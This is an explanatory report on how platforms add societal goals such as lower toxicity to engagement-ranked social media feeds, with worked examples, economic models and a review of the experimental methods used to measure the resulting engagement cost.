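# The engagement cost of adding societal goals to recommender systems

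## What does it mean to add a societal goal to a recommender?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a very large supply and ranks them. These systems produce the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Platforms rely on them because nobody could read everything. On Twitter, now X, some 42 million daily users write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (Lasser and Poechhacker, 2025).

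Many platforms once ranked posts newest first or by some other simple rule. Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking mainly by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Engagement is any user action on an item that the platform can log, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. Critics argue that this way of ranking favours outrage, misinformation and hostility between political camps. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to civic discourse.

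A platform adds a societal goal to a recommender by keeping the engagement predictions and also ranking for an aim other than engagement, such as less toxicity, less partisan hostility, better news or higher wellbeing. The engagement cost is how much less people use the feed than they would use the same feed without the goal.

### How a platform ranks a feed

Meta describes the Facebook feed as a sequence of steps. The system gathers recent posts from the user's friends, Pages and Groups, leaving out posts flagged for breaking the rules. It then feeds more than 100 prediction models thousands of signals, such as how often the user comments on videos or how many people have already liked a post. Each model estimates one thing, for example how likely the user is to share the post. The system combines the predictions into a single score per post and sorts the posts by score. It then adds recommended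 posts from strangers, and finally ads.

The formula that turns the predictions into one score is the value model. It is usually a weighted sum:

score = w1 × P(click) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × expected watch time

P(click) is the estimated chance that this user will click on this item. The platform sets the weights w1, w2 and w3, which determine how much a likely comment counts relative to a likely click.

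X has published much of its ranking code, including the weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code by the blogger JOPR, the August 2026 version starts with a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows the user 35. Its value model has about sixty terms, with weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts 0.234.

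These numbers also change. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of successive releases, reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026.

A penalty on predicted reports spares each viewer the posts they would personally object to, but that does not yet make it a societal goal. Someone who enjoys insults aimed at the other party will rarely report them, so the penalty hardly affects those posts in that person's feed, whereas a toxicity penalty would demote them.

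### Where the goal enters

Suppose a platform is ordering three posts for one user. It gives a weight of 1 to a click, 10 to a comment and 0.02 to each second of watch time. A classifier has scored each post's toxicity from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| Post | P(click) | P(comment) | Watch time | Engagement score | Toxicity | Score minus 1 × toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a party's voters | 0.20 | 0.08 | 15 s | 1.30 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
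| Friend's holiday video | 0.30 | 0.04 | 25 s | 1.20 | 0.0 | 1.20 |
| Local news report | 0.25 | 0.02 | 20 s | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Ranked by engagement alone, the attack comes first, then the video, then the news. The platform then subtracts v × toxicity from each item's score. If v is below 0.125, the order stays the same. Between 0.125 and about 0.64, the attack drops to second place, and above that it comes last. With v = 1, for example, the order is video, news, attack.

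Whether the change hurts engagement depends on which metric a team tracks. If the user looks at two posts and leaves, setting v = 1 lowers the posts' combined engagement score from 2.50 to 2.05, or 18%, and their average toxicity from 0.40 to 0.05. The drop in engagement comes entirely from expected comments, which fall from 0.12 to 0.06. Expected clicks rise from 0.50 to 0.55, and expected watch time rises from 40 seconds to 45.

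A platform can also add a societal goal through a demotion rule, which cuts a post's score by a fixed factor if the post meets a condition. Halving the score of any post above 0.7 in toxicity would lower the attack's score to 0.65 and again rank it last. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. A rule with a threshold is easy to explain, but a threshold of 0.7 would not affect a post with a toxicity of 0.69.

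A filter removes an item regardless of its score. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Instagram makes sensationalist or misleading posts ineligible for recommendation, however much engagement they attract. Several of the paper's authors worked on Instagram's policies. Filters often apply unevenly. X runs 26 fewer checks on a post when the viewer follows its author, so a post can be shown to followers but filtered out for everyone else.

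A platform can also use insertion, which means placing an item in the feed because of the kind of content it is and moving everything below it down a slot. For example, YouTube raises established news channels and health authorities in recommendations after a user has searched for news or health topics.

A platform can also keep the formula's terms but change their weights for one class of post. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher because of predicted comments and shares. In the example, setting the comment weight to zero for political posts would lower the attack's score to 0.50, the same score it got with the toxicity term. This doesn't require a toxicity classifier, but a courteous political post would also lose its comment points.

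Real feeds already contain many such rules. X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts in the same feed, and Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms put substantial weight on quality. So an experimenter who adds a societal goal to a live feed is usually comparing the result with a feed that already gives up some predicted engagement for other reasons, not with one ranked purely by engagement.

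### The kinds of signal

To affect the ranking, a societal goal must reach the ranker as a number. Cunningham and colleagues classify the possible sources of that number. Their scheme grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, mostly from seven large platforms and three universities, and a revised version of the paper appeared in 2025 in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*.

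| Signal | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action by a user on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality signal | A score for an item that is the same for every viewer and has a clear good and bad end | Toxicity, informativeness, clickbait |
| Item survey | A user's answer to a question about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform as a whole, or about their own attitudes or state | Satisfaction, wellbeing, political attitudes |
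| User control | A setting by which a user changes what appears later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

A large part of engagement's appeal is that it is more abundant than other signals. Platforms give item surveys to a small random sample of users, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between these predictions and real answers. That is a weak signal for any single post, though it may still help across billions of them. The wording of the survey also matters, and "worth your time" turned out to be a low standard that many posts meet. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used item surveys, but platforms that send staff to a workshop on non-engagement signals are probably not typical. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the practice "far from pervasive".

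At most a few percent of users use any control beyond the follow button. Answers to user-level surveys, such as how someone felt last week, are not about a particular post, so they cannot be a term in the value model the way a toxicity score can. Platforms mainly use these surveys to evaluate ranking changes after making them.

Quality signals can come from paid raters, classifiers trained on the raters' labels, rules of thumb, or patterns of engagement. Several platforms found that posts that appeal to a politically mixed audience tend to score better on other measures of quality. This is the idea behind ranking for bridging content, meaning posts that people on opposing sides both value.

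Language models have made quality signals much easier to produce. A platform once needed a labelled dataset for each trait it wanted to measure. Now it can describe a trait, such as compassion or hostility toward political opponents, in a paragraph and have a language model score posts for it. X already uses its Grok model to label posts that fish for replies. X says these posts get no credit for predicted replies, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that the last setting needed for this was switched on. Measuring a trait is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 2024, but deciding which traits deserve weight, and how much, is as hard as before.

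### What "platforms maximize engagement" means

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective. A toxicity penalty has to survive at each of them.

At the level of the ranking weight, the objective is a prediction about one user and one item that goes into the ranking formula. Before a new weight goes live, the team responsible tests it on a random group of users, typically for one or two weeks. The launch goal is defined by the changes the team measures in that experiment, including clicks, impressions (the number of items users see) and quality measures. The holdout goal covers a longer period, usually 6 to 12 months, over which the team compares a random group that never received its new features with everyone else. The company goal is the highest level, such as daily active users, revenue, or the share of impressions that break the platform's rules.

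The claim that platforms maximize engagement is close to true of ranking weights, where predicted clicks, likes and watch time dominate, but half true of launch goals and mostly false of company goals. Cunningham writes in his essay *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, but that leaders care most about whether users keep coming back and would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small gain in retention.

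People often confuse these levels in public arguments. When Arcamona and colleagues write that Instagram does not aim to keep people on the app for as long as possible, they are describing a company goal. A critic who points to a formula that relies heavily on predicted likes is describing ranking weights. Both can be right. Because of this mismatch, a toxicity term that lowers clicks during a two-week test may never launch, even at a company whose leaders would have accepted the tradeoff.

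### Engagement, retention and revenue

Changing a platform's ranking can reduce engagement, retention or revenue without necessarily reducing all three. Engagement is what users do with items. Retention is whether users keep coming back, which platforms measure by daily or monthly active users or by the number of sessions. Revenue comes mostly from advertising. Active time, the minutes a user spends using the app, is somewhere between a measure of engagement and a measure of retention.

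Platforms rank by engagement because they can measure it immediately for every item and it predicts slower measures, such as retention, fairly well but not perfectly. When YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell in the short run but retention rose in the long run. Cunningham distinguishes clickbait and scams, which attract clicks but drive people away, from nudity and partisan speech, which tend to attract clicks and bring people back. If he is right, a goal of reducing clickbait could lower engagement but raise retention, while a goal of reducing partisan hostility could lower both.

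Revenue is roughly the minutes people spend, times the number of ads per minute, times the price of an ad, and only the minutes depend directly on how much people like the feed. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that Meta's newer ad-selection system raised ad conversions (the purchases and sign-ups that follow an ad) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Better ad selection of that kind can earn more from the same minutes. X's code places ads only next to posts that it classes as safe for brands, so a feed with fewer hostile posts may have more room for ads even if people spend slightly less time in it. Revenue might also fall while total use holds steady, if the users who leave are the ones advertisers pay most to reach.

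In the three-post example, cutting average toxicity from 0.40 to 0.05 reduced predicted engagement by 18% for one user on one visit. A real platform can set v to any value, and each value gives a different trade-off between engagement and toxicity. The best of these trade-offs form what economists call a frontier. The results on a real platform also build up over years and vary widely between users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change on average may be a 10% change for a tenth of the users. An estimate of the trade-off therefore needs to specify how much use the platform loses for each unit of the goal it gains, over what period, and among which users.

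## Why might a societal goal cost engagement, and why might the cost be small?

If a platform already ranks each feed to get as much engagement as possible, any other ranking gets less. A toxicity penalty too weak to move any post has no effect. A stronger one lifts some posts above others that people would have engaged with more. This argument doesn't depend on toxicity and would apply equally to a rule favouring posts with an even number of words. It also doesn't establish how large the loss is, which could be 0.01% or 30%.

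### Are the most engaging posts worse?

The usual reason to expect a large loss of engagement is that engaging posts tend to be low quality. Many of the platform staff at the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues had found negative correlations between quality signals and predicted engagement, and many called them large. The pattern was stronger for political and health posts, and for posts that spread through long chains of sharing. In 2019 an internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be rated low quality by the company's own scoring system. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it.

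Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, studied news sharing on seven platforms, including X, LinkedIn and Truth Social. On every platform, lower-quality news sources drew more engagement than high-quality sources shared by the same person, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news*. Because this compares posts by the same person, the difference can't be explained by people with large followings sharing worse news.

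*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on what a ranker does with such posts. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

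The tweets the ranker chose were more partisan than the newest tweets and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations (SD). They expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. Each of these differences had a p-value below 0.001.

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, participants slightly preferred the ranker's choices (0.06 SD, p = 0.022), but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed (−0.18 SD, p = 0.005). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed, but that result covers the whole feed, so it doesn't prove that the ranker's political tweets caused the increase.

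The researchers built a third timeline by re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person said they wanted to see them. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they say they want is therefore a different goal from reducing partisan hostility. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and nobody used the third timeline, so the researchers could not measure its engagement cost.

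Other comparisons seem to show the opposite. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" tweets. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the ranked feeds in these comparisons also included quality terms, which makes the underlying correlation hard to determine.

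A feed that selects posts for both engagement and quality can mislead people about how the two are related. Suppose that half of all posts are engaging, half are good, and the two traits are unrelated. A platform gives a post one point for each trait and shows every post with at least one point. Two-thirds of the posts it shows are good, compared with half of all posts, so someone comparing this feed with an unranked one might conclude that ranking by engagement improves quality. Someone who looked only at the posts in the feed would find a correlation of −0.5 between the traits, because every post lacking one has the other, and might conclude that engaging posts tend to be bad. Both conclusions would be wrong, since the traits are unrelated. Any quality terms in Twitter's ranker would have tended to reduce the hostility that Milli and colleagues found, so their comparison may understate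 the effect of the engagement terms.

### Why people engage with things they don't want

Platforms commonly treat engagement as evidence of what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user who chooses partly on reflection and partly on impulse. They compare this user to a guest eating potato chips at a party. A host who refills the bowl because it is empty may not be helping the guest.

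In the model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item there is a probability q that the user, on reflection, still wants more. Once they don't, they leave unless the item they have just seen triggers an impulse to continue, which happens with probability p. Let b be the average benefit of an item while the user still wants more, on a scale where the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. Then, on average:

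session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (b − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) is the unwanted tail of the session. It adds to engagement and subtracts from welfare. The user knows about the tail in advance, and doesn't open the app at all if the net benefit would be negative. With invented values of q = 0.9 and b = 1.5, the results are:

| Chance that an item triggers the impulse (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
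|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Sessions grow from 10 items to 14, but the user's benefit falls from 5 to 1. If the platform had instead kept p at zero and found content that people wanted for longer, with q at about 0.93, sessions would have grown by the same amount and the benefit would have risen to 7. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform only wants its users to be happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed.

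In the model, impulse can benefit users if more tempting items are also more valuable. With b = 1.5 + 0.4p, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. A goal that makes content less tempting could therefore help or hurt users, depending on where the platform starts. It could also raise use, because a user who stays away at p = 0.85 would come back for sessions of 14 items at p = 0.8.

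Engagement can also rise while welfare falls even when users have perfect self-control. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024) argue in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* that this depends on whether harmful content is complementary to time spent, meaning that it makes an extra minute on the platform more worthwhile even as it makes the whole experience worse. For example, someone insulted by a stranger in a comment thread might wish the insult had never appeared but still want to stay and answer it.

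Suppose that a user spends t hours a day on a feed in which a share h of the posts is harmful, and gets a net benefit of

(1 + 0.5h) × t − t²/2 − h

The user chooses t but not h, and the best choice is t = 1 + 0.5h. With no harmful posts (h = 0), the user spends 1 hour and gets a benefit of 0.50. With h = 0.4, the user spends 1.2 hours and gets a benefit of 0.32. Time rises by 20% and the benefit falls by 36%, even though the user makes the best choice in both cases.

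Whether the platform gains depends on how many people leave. If everyone's best alternative is worth less than 0.32, nobody leaves, and total time rises by the full 20%. If the values of the alternatives are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of people using the platform falls from 50% to 32%, and total time falls by 23%. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models two platforms that compete for users by choosing how much of this content to show. In that model, making people more aware of harmful content can benefit all users but also increase the dominant platform's market share.

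A platform that sells ads profits from the extra time. One that charges a subscription can't charge more than the service is worth to its users, so harmful content lowers what it can earn. In their appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues add that harmful content can also be profitable under a subscription if people value a platform more when others are active on it. They also show that an ad-funded platform may profit from showing some harmful posts while publicly removing others, because users may like to see rule-breakers punished. A field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, reported in *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, gives the theory some support, because hiding toxic posts reduced the time users spent.

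Some content harms other people rather than the person who enjoys it. Cunningham reports that platforms have often been disappointed to find users fairly positive about content the platforms consider sensitive, such as nudity and partisan speech. Demoting a popular insult aimed at the opposing political party may reduce engagement and leave the insult's audience less satisfied. Any benefit goes to the people insulted and to public life, so the platform can't expect grateful users to make up for the lost engagement.

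### Why a small weight can be cheap

On the frontier, a platform can't get more of the societal goal without losing engagement. The feed that maximizes engagement is at one end. The frontier is almost flat near that end, so a platform that starts there can make some progress on the societal goal while losing little engagement.

To see why, take a feed ranked purely by engagement and subtract v × toxicity from each post's score. This swaps two posts only if their engagement scores differ by less than v times the difference in their toxicity. Doubling v roughly doubles the number of pairs close enough to swap, and it also doubles the average engagement lost per swap, so the total loss quadruples. The toxicity avoided in each swap doesn't depend on how close the engagement scores were, so the total gain only doubles. For small v:

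engagement loss ≈ (k/2) × v²

Here k measures how sharply engagement curves downward from its peak. Suppose that v = 1 costs 0.2% of active time and cuts exposure to toxic posts by 3%. These numbers are invented, and the others follow from them:

| Weight v | Loss of active time | Cut in toxic exposure | Loss per percentage point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 3% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 6% | 0.13 |
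| 5 | 5.0% | 15% | 0.33 |

Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, derives the whole frontier for a simple case. If a platform shows a fixed number of items, and its predictions for engagement and quality follow a joint normal distribution, the frontier is exactly an ellipse. In simulations with several other distributions it came out more egg-shaped. Let r be the correlation between the two predictions, and measure v so that v = 1 gives them equal weight. The engagement that ranking adds over a random selection, as a share of the most it could add, is

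(1 + rv) / √(1 + 2rv + v²)

When v is small, this is close to 1 − (1 − r²)v²/2. The approximation doesn't depend on the sign of r, which is surprising given how much of the debate is about whether engagement and quality are negatively correlated. With v = 0.1, the loss is 0.48% if r = −0.3 and 0.43% if r = +0.3. A negative correlation means that the feed starts out with worse posts, but it hardly changes how much engagement is lost by making a first small improvement. The sign matters much more at v = 1, where the loss is 41% if r = −0.3 and 19% if r = +0.3.

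When posts tie on the main score, a recommender can serve a societal goal without lowering that score. Participants in the Twitter study could only answer yes, no or indifferent when asked if they wanted to see a tweet, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets that didn't attack the other side, instead of at random, the timeline contained far less hostility than Twitter's ranking or the chronological one. This didn't lower anyone's stated-preference score or show people more tweets from their own side.

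*Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) estimated a frontier between engagement and quality in Reddit's largest politics community, measuring engagement by comments and quality by the credibility of an article's publisher. Moehring used Reddit's published code to find the scores that ordered posts, compared posts just before and after one overtook another, and used the results to model what people would comment on under other rankings. In the model, a feed that put credibility first got 5.0% fewer comments than a personalized feed that maximized engagement. A compromise got 2.0% fewer and raised the average user's share of engagement with high-credibility publishers by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible gain. If the loss grew in proportion to the gain, half of the gain would require a 2.5% loss. Under the squared rule, a 2.0% loss would bring about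 63% of the gain. The estimate fits a curved frontier, but it comes from a model of one community and not from an experiment with the new feed.

### When the argument fails

A filter removes a post no matter how engaging it is, so it can lose more engagement than swapping two posts with nearly equal scores would. In the earlier three-post example, a user who sees two posts would get the news report, with an engagement score of 0.85, instead of the attack, with 1.30. Filtering twice as many posts of this kind loses about twice as much engagement, and even the first removals lose a lot.

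A large weight on a societal goal moves the feed away from the flat part of the engagement curve, where changes in ranking have little effect on engagement. In an extreme case, an experiment by Kalra (2025) covering 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India replaced ranking with a random choice of posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and use fell by 35%. Random selection is a very inefficient way to reduce toxicity, so the result does not show how much a well-designed penalty would reduce engagement.

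Feeds also change in jumps, as the feed in the three-post example did at v = 0.125. These jumps average out across millions of users with many posts to choose from, but less so in a small community where everyone sees the same few posts. The top positions matter a lot too. Moehring found that moving a post from second place to first raised its comments by 43.6%.

Engagement may rise steeply up to its peak and then drop abruptly, rather than levelling off. In the impulse model above, sessions are longest at p = 0.833, where they last 15 items and the user is about to give up the app. Reducing p by 0.01 shortens sessions by about 2%, because engagement is still rising steeply just below the peak. Users have different breaking points, so the curve for a whole platform would be smoother, but a model with one type of user gives no reason to expect that curve to be flat near its peak.

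Finally, most feeds are already below peak engagement because they contain quality terms. With the invented numbers above, raising v from 0 to 1 loses 0.2% of active time, but raising it from 2 to 3 loses 1.0%. Adding a civility term to a feed that already has quality terms may cause the larger loss.

### What if the feed isn't at the frontier?

All of this assumes that the platform has found the ranking with the most engagement for a given level of quality, which is hard to do. A full ranking formula often has hundreds of terms, and Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that keep people coming back. Experiments to find these weights would need to be large, long and numerous. Data on past behaviour are more plentiful, but users who comment a lot differ from others in ways the analyst can't see.

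If the weights are off, a new term may happen to correct them. Suppose that the first bit of weight on civility raises active time at a rate of 0.3% per unit, with the same curvature as before:

change in active time (%) = 0.3v − 0.2v²

Then v = 1 raises active time by 0.1%, v = 1.5 leaves it unchanged, and v = 5 lowers it by 3.5% instead of 5%. The 0.3 could just as easily be negative, and then v = 1 would lower active time by 0.5%. Platforms run tests constantly, so they have probably found many of the gains that appear within two weeks.

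Platforms can more easily miss gains that take months to appear. A ranker tuned for clicks may maximize clicks but retain far fewer users than it could. Many workshop participants believed that adding quality terms to the ranking objective raises long-term retention, and Facebook's and YouTube's tests of demoting low-quality content somewhat support this view. On a platform with such a ranker, adding a societal goal can raise retention even if clicks fall.

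Platforms probably differ in how far they are from the frontier. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that alternative rankings typically reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. The researchers don't know why.

The frontier can also move. Cunningham argues that a company can trade one aim for another more freely than a single ranking formula allows, because it can move staff between teams as well as change weights. For example, if engineers build a better toxicity classifier, the ranker demotes fewer harmless posts by mistake, so the same cut in toxicity reduces engagement less.

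### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about what an experiment will find.

| If this is true | A small weight | A large weight or a filter | After several months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed is at a smooth peak | Almost no loss | A steep loss | The loss remains |
| The feed already gives up engagement for quality | A loss in proportion to the weight | A steeper loss | The loss remains |
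| Engaging posts leave their viewers worse off | Less time per user | Much less time per user | More people join or return, which offsets some or all of the loss |
| The ranker maximizes a short-run proxy | A loss in the proxy | A larger loss in the proxy | Retention recovers or rises |
| The weights are poorly tuned | A gain or a loss | Usually a loss | Much the same as at first |

A test of one small weight that finds no significant loss gives little evidence of whether the feed was at its peak or poorly tuned. In the invented examples, a feed at its peak loses 0.2% of active time at v = 1 and a poorly tuned one gains 0.1%, so an experiment would have to detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points to tell them apart. At v = 5 the difference is 1.5 points, which is easier to detect, but the platform would have to accept a loss of 3.5% or 5% among the users in the test.

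## How is the cost measured, and how small a cost can a study detect?

In the invented examples, a feed at its engagement peak and a poorly tuned one differed by 0.3 percentage points. Most published experiments are far too small to detect a gap of that size.

Studies measure the engagement cost in four ways: short tests by platforms, long holdouts, browser extensions that re-rank a real feed without the platform's help, and simulated feeds in the lab. In all four, only some people get a new feed, so none can measure how users would affect each other if everyone's feed changed.

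### Tests and holdouts inside platforms

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more of these tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Tests usually last three days to three months.

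Experiments run by the platform itself give the most complete picture of use. The platform can draw on its whole supply of posts, enrol millions of people, and record what they do on every device, including which ads they see. But these experiments usually last a week or two, and people take longer than that to change their habits. Workshop participants estimated that half of a ranking change's eventual effect on daily active users appears in about a month. If the effect grows from zero along a smooth exponential curve, 28% of it has appeared by day 14, and the average over the two weeks is 15% of the final figure. A change that will eventually cost 1% of daily users would therefore show an average loss of 0.15% in a two-week experiment.

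Short tests also over-represent heavy users, because someone who opens an app once a month has less than a one-in-four chance of opening it during a one-week test.

Long holdouts give slower effects time to appear. At least seven platforms have run an experiment of three months or more on a single feature. Many holdouts instead cover everything a team has launched, so a fall in use could come from a toxicity penalty, a redesigned comment button or both. Platforms also tend to stop a test early if its effects are very large, whether good or bad, and they save long holdouts for their most important launches. A civility term that sharply lowers clicks may therefore never get a long test.

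### Re-ranking a real feed from outside

Researchers outside the companies can't change a platform's ranker, but they can change what a consenting participant's browser displays. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to do this with a browser extension:

1. The participant opens the feed, and the extension catches the batch of posts that the platform sends before the browser displays it. X sends about 35 at a time.
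2. The extension forwards the posts to the researchers' server, where a classifier or language model scores each one for a trait such as hostility.
3. The server moves posts up or down, and may remove some or add others. The extension then passes the new batch to the page.
4. The extension logs which posts reach the screen, what the participant likes or shares, and how long the feed stays open.

Two large experiments have used this method. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) re-ranked hostile political posts on X for 1,256 people over ten days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months.

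Scoring the posts takes time, and a slow feed could drive people away whatever its content, so the control group needs the extension too, with the same delay. In the X experiment, the feed took about three seconds longer to open for everyone, and only 24 participants mentioned the delay. In every group, Stray and colleagues made their server wait 500 milliseconds before answering, and they introduced this delay gradually over each person's first two weeks.

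The method works only on desktop computers, because phone apps block this kind of interception. Stray and colleagues recruited people who said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a desktop. Suppose someone at 30% spends 5% less time on the desktop site. The extension records a 5% fall, but their total use falls by only 1.5% if their phone use stays the same, and not at all if they spend that time on their phone instead.

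An extension that only reorders posts is also limited to the few dozen that the platform has already picked, largely for predicted engagement. It can move ten hostile posts to the bottom of a batch of 35, but it can't search for the most engaging civil posts among the thousands that X didn't select. A platform could run that search, so it might lose less engagement for the same reduction in hostility. Three of the five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge partly avoided this limit by adding posts that the researchers had collected.

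The platform's ranker keeps learning during the experiment. A participant who never sees hostile posts can't like them, so the ranker may start sending fewer. The researchers then measure the combined effect of their own change and the ranker's response to it.

Participants are volunteers, and paying them can hide a loss of retention. Piccardi and colleagues paid $20, asked people to use X every day, sent reminders, and excluded anyone who loaded the feed fewer than ten times. The payment and reminders gave people a reason to keep opening a feed they found dull, and the exclusion rule removed those who quit early. According to The Decoder, participants knew their feeds would change but not in which direction.

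Large samples are hard to get this way. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and 5,294 still had it in January 2025, near the end of the experiment. Dropouts shrink the sample. They would bias the comparison only if the new ranking affected who left, and the researchers found no sign that it did.

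On Bluesky, a smaller network with an open design, researchers can write the ranker themselves, which gives them far more control over what enters the feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that gave 2,000 American users one of three custom feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. But the researchers had to build their own imitation of an engagement-based feed, and a commercial ranker tuned over many years might be harder to match.

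### Simulated feeds

In a lab study, participants scroll through an imitation of a social media site or look at saved posts. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), for example, used screenshots of Reddit's popular page to study how a post's position and displayed engagement affect the way people see it. Researchers can show everyone the same posts, which reduces noise, so a small study can detect effects that differences between real feeds would hide.

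The drawback of lab studies is that participants don't decide whether to open the app again the next day. They also see posts by strangers on an unfamiliar site and know they are being watched. Researchers can therefore use a simulated feed to help find out whether people click on hostile posts more often than civil ones, but they can learn little about retention from it.

### Totals and rates can move in opposite directions

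Suppose that a user sees 100 posts a day and likes 5 of them. After a platform adds a toxicity penalty, the user sees 90 posts and likes 4.7. Total likes have fallen by 6%, while likes per post have risen from 5.0% to 5.2%. Both figures are correct, because

total likes = posts seen × likes per post

and the first factor fell by more than the second rose. This can happen if the penalty demotes posts that kept the user scrolling but that they rarely liked.

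Something similar seems to have happened on X. ScienceBlog reports that in the published version of the X experiment, people who saw less hostility spent somewhat less time on the platform and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The totals would matter more than the rates to a platform that sells ads between posts.

Average time per user can also rise because light users leave. If 100 users spend an average of 20 minutes a day and the ten lightest users, who average 5 minutes, quit, the average among those who stay rises to 21.7 minutes while total use falls by 2.5%. Analysts avoid this by averaging over everyone they originally assigned, counting zero minutes for those who left.

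Rates also require a reliable count of posts seen, which a study may not have. A software fault made that count unreliable on Facebook for the early part of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so Stray and colleagues dropped the engagement rate they had planned to report and used total actions instead. Two totals can also move in opposite directions. One of their rankers reduced the time people spent on Reddit but increased the number of actions they took there.

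### Using what people did before the experiment

Some people use social media for three hours a day and others for three minutes. If chance puts a few more heavy users in one group, that group will look more engaged even if the ranking has no effect. Researchers can correct for much of this imbalance by recording each person's use before the new ranking starts.

The simplest correction is difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

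effect = (new ranking after − new ranking before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose the group with the new ranking falls from 23 minutes a day to 20.5, and the control group from 22 to 20. The first group fell by 2.5 minutes and the control group by 2, so the estimated effect of the new ranking is a loss of half a minute a day. Comparing only the later figures would suggest a gain of half a minute, because the first group started a minute higher. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking. Random assignment makes that true on average, even if an election ends halfway through the study.

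The noise removed by subtracting a person's earlier use depends on ρ, the correlation between their use before and after the start. If the variance of use is σ² in both periods, the variance of the change is 2(1 − ρ)σ². With ρ = 0.8 that is 0.4σ², which is 60% less than σ². With ρ below 0.5 it is more than σ², so the subtraction makes the estimate noisier.

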